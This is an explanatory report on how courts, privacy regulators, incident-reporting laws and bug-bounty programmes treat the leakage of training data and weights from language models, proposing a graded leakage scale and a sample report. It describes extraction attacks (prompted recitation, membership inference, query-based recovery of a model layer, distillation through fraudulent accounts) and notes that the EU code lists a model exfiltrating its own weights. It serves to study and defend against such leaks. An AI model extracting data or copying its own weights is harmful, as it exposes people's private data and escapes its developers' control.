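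In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria relied on evidence that Llama would not produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to bring out training text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Judge William Alsup took it for granted that the models had kept compressed copies, and still found the training lawful. (He ruled separately that fair use did not cover the library of pirated books Anthropic had built.)

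Neither ruling sets a safe number of words. The 50-word figure in *Kadrey* comes from particular tests on particular books. Cooper and colleagues later classed 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates, as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B. Their threshold was low enough to include passages that no user would ever see, so both findings can be right. *Bartz* is even less informative about extraction, because the judge assumed memorization instead of examining it.

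Lemley and Cooper try to predict how American courts will decide whether a language model contains a copy of a work. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is an object in which a work is "fixed", or stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper look at how much a user has to supply to get the work out. A user can retrieve the contents of a stored file by supplying only its name. Microsoft Word can also produce *Hamlet*, but only if somebody types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains the play. Language models fall between these cases, and whether a model contains a copy depends on the work.

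The two books that Lemley and Cooper discuss for Llama 3.1 70B are the easy cases. They think a court would probably find a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel in the model, because the model produces it every time, but they see no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, because the model doesn't produce it even after thousands of attempts.

The hard case is a work that the model outputs about once in a thousand attempts. Some argue that if the model contains that work, it must also contain the other 999 outputs, and by the same reasoning more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It makes more sense to say that the model creates each text when prompted, so no copy exists until the text appears.

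They acknowledge the weakness in this argument. The memorized passage might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has a probability of 1 in 100 million, which would make the passage 100,000 times as likely as any of the others. Another thousand attempts would probably produce the passage again, but not the others. The passage is more likely because the model was trained on the book, which is a good reason to treat it differently from the rest.

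The effort needed also depends on the method, since a search can quickly find passages that random sampling would rarely produce. A court that asks whether extraction is "straightforward" therefore has to choose a method as well as a number of attempts, and decide whether to test the chat service or the weights behind it. Lemley and Cooper accept that a model could become an infringing copy without any change to its weights if researchers find a better extraction method.

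A court that finds a copy may still excuse it as trivial. Courts usually do this when the defendant took only a small part of the work, but they have also excused copies of whole works that appeared on screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a text behind effective safeguards might be excused for the same reason, though no court has held this. Such a rule would give providers a reason to install good filters, but it would do little for the publisher of an open-weight model, since users can run the weights without any filter.

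The U.S. Copyright Office took a different view in its 2025 report on AI training. According to Lemley and Cooper, the Office reasons that weights are stored in a fixed form, so anything they contain is also a fixed copy. They object that it cites no case for this. Under the Office's approach, whether a model is a copy of a work depends on whether it has retained a substantial amount of the work's protected expression, not on how hard that expression is to extract. This brings the Office closer to the Munich court.

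The difference matters most for open-weight models. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads them makes another copy, even if they only use the model to write code. Lemley and Cooper think this is a poor result and would prefer a rule based on what reaches users, but they doubt that current law allows it.

Both approaches require separate evidence for each work, which takes a lot of computation to gather. Lemley and Cooper mention that testing about 0.1% of the books in Books3 took more than a year of computing time on graphics processors. It would be nearly impossible for a developer to produce a complete list of the works its model contains, so a court could hardly expect one.

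### When a model counts as personal data

European privacy law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which covers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For every person in the training data, there must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by methods that work only some of the time. The likelihood that queries would bring the data out, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

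Because the test applies to every person, a low average is not enough. A developer might show that its model reproduces only one in 10,000 training passages, but if one of those contains a private individual's medical history, the model fails the test. The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant". If a model produces someone's unlisted phone number in one out of 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes about 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those attempts cost very little, but the attacker would also have to recognize the right number among thousands of wrong ones. A regulator would have to judge whether anyone is reasonably likely to go to that trouble.

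The Board accepts several kinds of evidence, including records of how the developer selected and cleaned the data, the use of differential privacy, and the results of attacks on the finished model. The attacks include membership inference, so an attack that yields only a yes or no can count against a developer. Resistance to known attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others. Access also matters, because a model that anyone can download faces more attackers than one kept inside a company. A model that fails the Board's test is not automatically unlawful, but its developer has to comply with privacy law when storing and using it.

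The opinion departed from the view of Hamburg's privacy regulator, which had argued five months earlier that language models store no personal data because they break text into tokens and keep only the relationships between them. OpenAI made a similar argument in Munich, and both arguments have difficulty explaining how a model can recite training data such as a real person's address.

In July 2025, the French regulator CNIL advised developers to test whether attackers can recover personal data from their models and to document the results. It also accepted that a system built on a model that isn't anonymous may fall outside privacy law if its safeguards make extraction sufficiently unlikely. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case unrelated to AI, that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can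 identify the people concerned. By the same logic, whether a model is anonymous might depend on who has it and what they can do with it.

### Reporting stolen weights

Laws on reporting AI incidents focus on model weights, and most require a report only if someone is injured. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

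New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft of weights even when no one was injured, if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's definitions closely.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. One example it gives of such a breach is the exfiltration of a model's weights, including by the model itself.

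| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Does a theft of weights have to cause injury? | Yes | Yes, following California | No |

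The injury requirement excludes the thefts that developers probably worry about most. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and used it quietly for its own research, neither state's rule on weights would require a report, because the company could not trace any injury to the theft. If the thief later used the model in an attack that killed someone, the company would not know it had anything to report until it connected the attack to the theft.

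None of the definitions specifies how much of a model must be taken. Someone who copies half of the layers has arguably exfiltrated weights, but not a working model. The code requires the breach to be serious, which leaves room for judgement. In the two states, the share hardly matters, because even the theft of the complete file doesn't count without an injury.

These rules are a poor fit for recovering parameters through queries. Carlini and colleagues calculated the last layer of two OpenAI models using only answers that the service was designed to give, without opening any files. The weights they recovered were equivalent to the stored weights but not identical. Even if someone did this without permission, it would be a stretch to call it access to the weights or exfiltration.

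Distillation is even further from being a weight incident, because no weights leave the company. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges took place with Alibaba's accounts would not qualify under any of the three rules. A company could argue that using thousands of fraudulent accounts amounts to a cyberattack under the EU code, but the code's wording is aimed at security breaches, and these accounts used the service much as customers do.

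A chatbot reciting a novel is not a reportable incident under these rules either. If it discloses personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply, which gives organizations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security, so a model's recitation of training data in answer to an ordinary question may not qualify.

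Small models are exempt from these reporting duties. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The AI Act's duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵. Meta's largest LLaMA model, which leaked in 2023, took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, so it would have fallen below both thresholds. The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so a company whose logs miss a slow theft over 200 days breaks no deadline by not reporting it.

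## Graded scales of leakage

A yes-or-no test for leakage treats revealing one patient's presence in a dataset the same as leaking a complete copy of a model. A ban on any leakage of weights would also forbid all use of the model, because its outputs reveal some information about them. Companies that receive reports of security flaws need finer distinctions to decide what to fix first and what to pay for.

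### Scales already in use

Microsoft grades reported flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. For leaks through an AI model's answers, the grade depends on what an attacker can learn and on how the company classifies the material:

| What an attacker can learn | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
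| A property of the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a disease | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown attribute of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft's scale has no separate grade for partial recovery. A flaw counts only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", and Microsoft gives no figure for this. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 patients are in a dataset, and a membership test correctly flags 20% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. The test would flag 200 members and 99 non-members. A flagged patient would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of being in the dataset, and Microsoft would have to judge whether that is sufficient.

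The grade for weights is also unclear. Microsoft describes model theft as inferring or extracting "the architecture or weights", but its example is a functionally equivalent copy. A flaw that revealed one dimension of a confidential model would be Critical under the literal description, but not if the example sets the threshold.

These grades don't cover ordinary theft of the weight file. Microsoft (2023) explained that stealing weights through a misconfigured storage account comes under its existing rules on information disclosure. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was not changing its criteria for when a flaw needs a fix, although people were finding flaws faster.

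Google (2023) published more clear-cut criteria for rewarding reports about its AI products, and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still contained them in March 2025. Extracted training data qualified only if it revealed "sensitive, non-public information". Google sent copyright complaints to a different channel. Model theft qualified only if the attacker obtained the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model.

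That rule excluded nearly everything researchers have achieved by querying models. Even a functionally equivalent copy, Microsoft's example of model theft, would not have qualified at Google. The rules also listed "membership inference" as another name for training data extraction, yet they required the attacker to reconstruct the text. A tester who proved that a patient's record was in a dataset, but recovered none of it, would probably have earned nothing.

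The requirement that leaked information be non-public is hard for an outsider to meet. Nasr and colleagues confirmed ChatGPT's leaks by finding the same text in public web collections, so every phone number they confirmed was already on the web. To confirm a leak of secret text, a tester must already have the text, perhaps because it is their own or a canary they planted, or else the company has to check.

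In October 2025, Google moved AI bug reports to a separate programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme covers attacks that exfiltrate model parameters or "leak sensitive information without user approval". The quoted phrase seems to fit a user's private files better than training text. Miliani's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (2025) describes the parameters in scope as complete, detailed and confidential, so recovering a single layer probably still doesn't qualify.

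The two companies also seem to rank the leaks differently. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google offers $15,000 for reports of sensitive data exfiltration and at most $5,000 for reports of model theft, while Microsoft grades model theft higher. The comparison is loose, because a reward also reflects which reports a company wants to attract.

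0DIN's *Security boundary* describes another reward programme's category, "Weights & Layers Disclosure". The harm described is that an attacker could clone the model, but one layer is not enough to do this.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and the access required, but doesn't grade their severity. Partial recovery comes under several headings. In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record works out a sensitive detail. In model inversion, the attacker produces an image that resembles a class of training images but doesn't reproduce any one of them. NIST counts recovering a single layer's weights as model extraction, so that category includes results of very different value.

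### Four things to grade

A graded scale could replace "leaked or not" with a rating of what the attacker obtained, the effort it took, the strength of the evidence or the likely harm. A useful scale should have grades that correspond to harm, allow comparisons between models, and produce the same result whether the provider or an outsider applies it. It should also be hard for a provider to improve its grade without fixing the leak.

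| Scale | Follows harm? | Comparable between models? | Repeatable by outsiders? | How to satisfy it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content obtained | Loosely | Yes, with fixed definitions | Usually for text, rarely for weights | Cut off replies just below a limit |
| Effort | Poorly | Only with the same method | Partly | Test with a weak method |
| Evidence | No | Only with equally good controls | Yes, if the controls are public | Use too few controls |
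| Harm | Yes | Yes, with shared definitions | Often not | Label the data as less sensitive |

Scales can grade leakage by the content extracted. For training data, the steps could be membership, an attribute, a fragment, a passage of at least 50 tokens and a whole document. For weights, they could be a fact about the design, one layer, a working equivalent and a full copy. Data and weights need separate scales because protecting one may do nothing for the other. For example, NIST points out that differential privacy offers no guarantee against model extraction. Distillation doesn't fit either scale well, so it is more informative to report how often the distilled model agrees with the original on stated inputs.

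The data steps are only roughly in order, because a fragment of a medical letter may be just the hospital's address, while a single attribute may be the diagnosis. NIST also notes that some models reveal email addresses at rates above 8% but may attach them to the wrong people. An address with the wrong name is a correct fragment and a wrong attribute, and a report should record both.

Fixed lengths make results comparable, but they are easy to exploit. If a filter stops every reply after 49 matching tokens, no reply contains a "passage", yet an attacker who collects 200 different fragments has about 7,300 words. The scale should apply to everything the attacker can assemble within the budget rather than to the longest reply.

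An effort scale could use the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of successful extraction. Cost in dollars is easier to understand but less stable. If a secret takes 3,000 attempts at $0.002 each, extracting it costs $6. If the provider halves its prices, the cost drops to $3 even though the model hasn't changed.

The cost of extracting data or weights does not measure the harm of the leak. The last layer of OpenAI's ada model cost about $4 to recover, and most of a *Harry Potter* novel cost about $120 to extract from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A scale that rates cheaper leaks as more severe would rank the layer far above the novel, regardless of which leak did more harm.

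An effort figure should also be reported with the result it achieved. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes a single session that Google called "model extraction". The number of prompts measures the attackers' effort, but not the quality of their copy. Even when the result is clear, the least effort known to achieve it is only an upper limit on what a better attacker would need. For example, a provider that tests its model with random sampling can report that extracting a passage takes a million attempts, when a search guided by the model's probabilities might find it immediately.

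A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for leakage, not how much leaked. A nine-digit canary can give a p-value of one in a billion, while a novel tested against 99 controls can't give one below 1 in 100, even if the model recites every page. With enough data, slight leakage can also produce a tiny p-value.

Evidence therefore works better as a threshold than as a grade. An investigator would have to reach a stated level of evidence before claiming that anything leaked, and would then use the other scales to describe the leak. The test also needs a minimum number of controls. Suppose a provider promises to act on any leak with a p-value of 1% or less, but uses only 50 controls. The lowest possible p-value is then 1 in 51, or about 2%, so the provider would never have to act.

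A harm scale has to reflect both how sensitive the leaked material is and how public it already is. Leaking an unlisted phone number does more harm than leaking one printed on a shop's website. For weights, the harm depends on what the model can do and whether anyone can already download it.

It is hard to decide who should assign the grade. Microsoft relies on its own data classes, which an outsider may not know. If a company classified its customers' emails as General instead of Confidential, a leaked email would fall from Important to Moderate with no change to the model. Simple factual questions would leave less room for this, such as whether the text identifies a living person, whether a stranger can find it with an ordinary web search, and whether the person supplied it in confidence. Two outsiders could still answer differently, but readers would see which answers they disagreed on.

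A harm grade should also specify who is harmed. A scale designed for privacy will rate the extraction of a copyrighted novel as minor because anyone can buy the book. The author may still consider the extraction a serious harm, and courts apply quite different thresholds.

### One patient and one novel

Suppose a test confirms that a particular person was in a study of patients with a rare disease, and another test extracts the whole of a public-domain novel. These invented ratings run from 0 to 10, with a higher rating for effort meaning an easier extraction:

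| Scale | One patient's membership | Public-domain novel |
|---|---|---|
| Content obtained | 1 | 10 |
| Ease of extraction | 3 | 7 |
| Evidence | 6 | 10 |
| Harm | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 27 |
| Product | 162 | 0 |

The patient's loss cannot be reversed, whereas the novel was free to download before the test and still is. Yet the novel scores higher on three of the four scales and in total. Multiplying the ratings ranks the patient first, but only because the novel's harm rating is zero. If a cautious grader raises that rating to 1, the novel's product becomes 700 and it ranks first again.

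Microsoft's table handles these cases better. If the study's records are confidential, the membership leak is Moderate, and if the novel is classed as Public, its leak is Low. But the table never grades a membership leak above Moderate, even when everyone in the dataset has the disease and a "yes" reveals the diagnosis. Microsoft would grade inferring that diagnosis as Important, so the same answer could be graded Moderate or Important, depending on which row the grader used.

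### One score or a profile

A single score lets people who have to act on hundreds of reports rank them, and it is easier to put in a contract or a law than a page of measurements. The security industry already scores ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a project of the security organization OWASP, aims to provide a score for AI. It argues that traditional systems don't adequately capture attacks with specially crafted inputs, and that a score must account for changes when developers retrain models.

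The objection is that a score doesn't show the judgement behind it. Google's older reward table, for example, combined an attack's impact with its probability. Attacks with high impact and low probability, low impact and high probability, or medium values of both all earned $1,337. Google can reasonably pay the same for all three, but a hospital choosing a model would want to know which one it faced.

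Google's definition of impact also included the number of users at risk. Counting users makes sense for a company with a limited budget for repairs, but it lowers the rating of a leak that ruins one person's life. Another organization might leave the number out and so score the same leak differently, even if it agreed with Google on the facts.

A profile reports the values separately. If prices fall, only the effort entry has to change. If two people dispute the harm, they can still agree on what came out of the model and how often. However, a profile doesn't provide a ranking, a company can advertise its best entry and leave out the rest, and journalists will probably reduce the profile to one number.

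The stronger case is for publishing the profile and letting each user add a score for a stated purpose. Software security works much like this, since a vulnerability score normally comes with a short code listing the separate ratings behind it. The arithmetic for the patient and the novel suggests two more rules. Evidence should be required to claim a leak but shouldn't add to its score, so that a harmless leak doesn't score higher just because it is certain. Leaks should also be ranked by harm before quantity, because leaking a patient's diagnosis is more harmful than leaking any amount of public-domain text.

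### A sample report

The data leak in this form is invented. The weight leak is the recovery of ada's last layer by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues.

| Entry | Data leak | Weight leak |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One customer's nine-digit phone number, in a shop's chatbot fine-tuned on customer emails | Width and last layer of OpenAI's ada |
| Access | Finished text only, with web search off | Probabilities of the top five tokens, with adjustable scores |
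| Safeguards | No bypass | No bypass, and OpenAI gave permission |
| Procedure | A prompt with the customer's name and town but no digits, sampled 1,000 times | Calculation from the answers to many queries |
| Success rule | All nine digits correct | Exact width, and a small error after aligning the layer with the true one |
| Content obtained | The full number, in 20 of 1,000 attempts | A width of 1,024, and the layer up to an unknown change of coordinates |
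| Effort | About 150 attempts for a 95% chance, or $0.15 at $0.001 each | $1 for the width and $4 for the layer |
| Evidence | The shop confirmed that the number was in the emails; p-value of 0.01 from 99 controls | OpenAI confirmed the width; the layer's typical error was 0.0005, against about 0.02 for random weights |
| False positives | None in 99 controls, so the true rate could be up to about 3% | No rate reported |
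| Harm | A private person's unlisted number, absent from web searches | No immediate practical use and no working copy |
| Still unknown | How many other customers' numbers the chatbot reveals | The earlier layers |
| Later changes | None yet | OpenAI restricted the interface |

The controls in the data leak are 99 people who don't appear in the emails. The tester made 1,000 attempts for each and never got the right number. The tester got the customer's number in 20 of 1,000 attempts, so the estimated generation probability is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the chatbot had also given one particular wrong number 35 times, an attacker would probably try that one first. The form should mention any wrong number that appears more often than the right one, because it affects how useful the leak is.

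Partial recovery goes in the same entry as full recovery. If the chatbot had revealed only the first six digits, "content obtained" would be "six of nine digits, leaving 1,000 candidates". For ada, it would be what someone can calculate from the layer.

The phone number would have qualified under Google's older rules, but the layer probably would not have. Under Microsoft's table, the phone number would be Important if the emails were confidential. If the model were confidential, the layer could be Critical or not qualify at all, depending on how much accuracy Microsoft considers sufficient.
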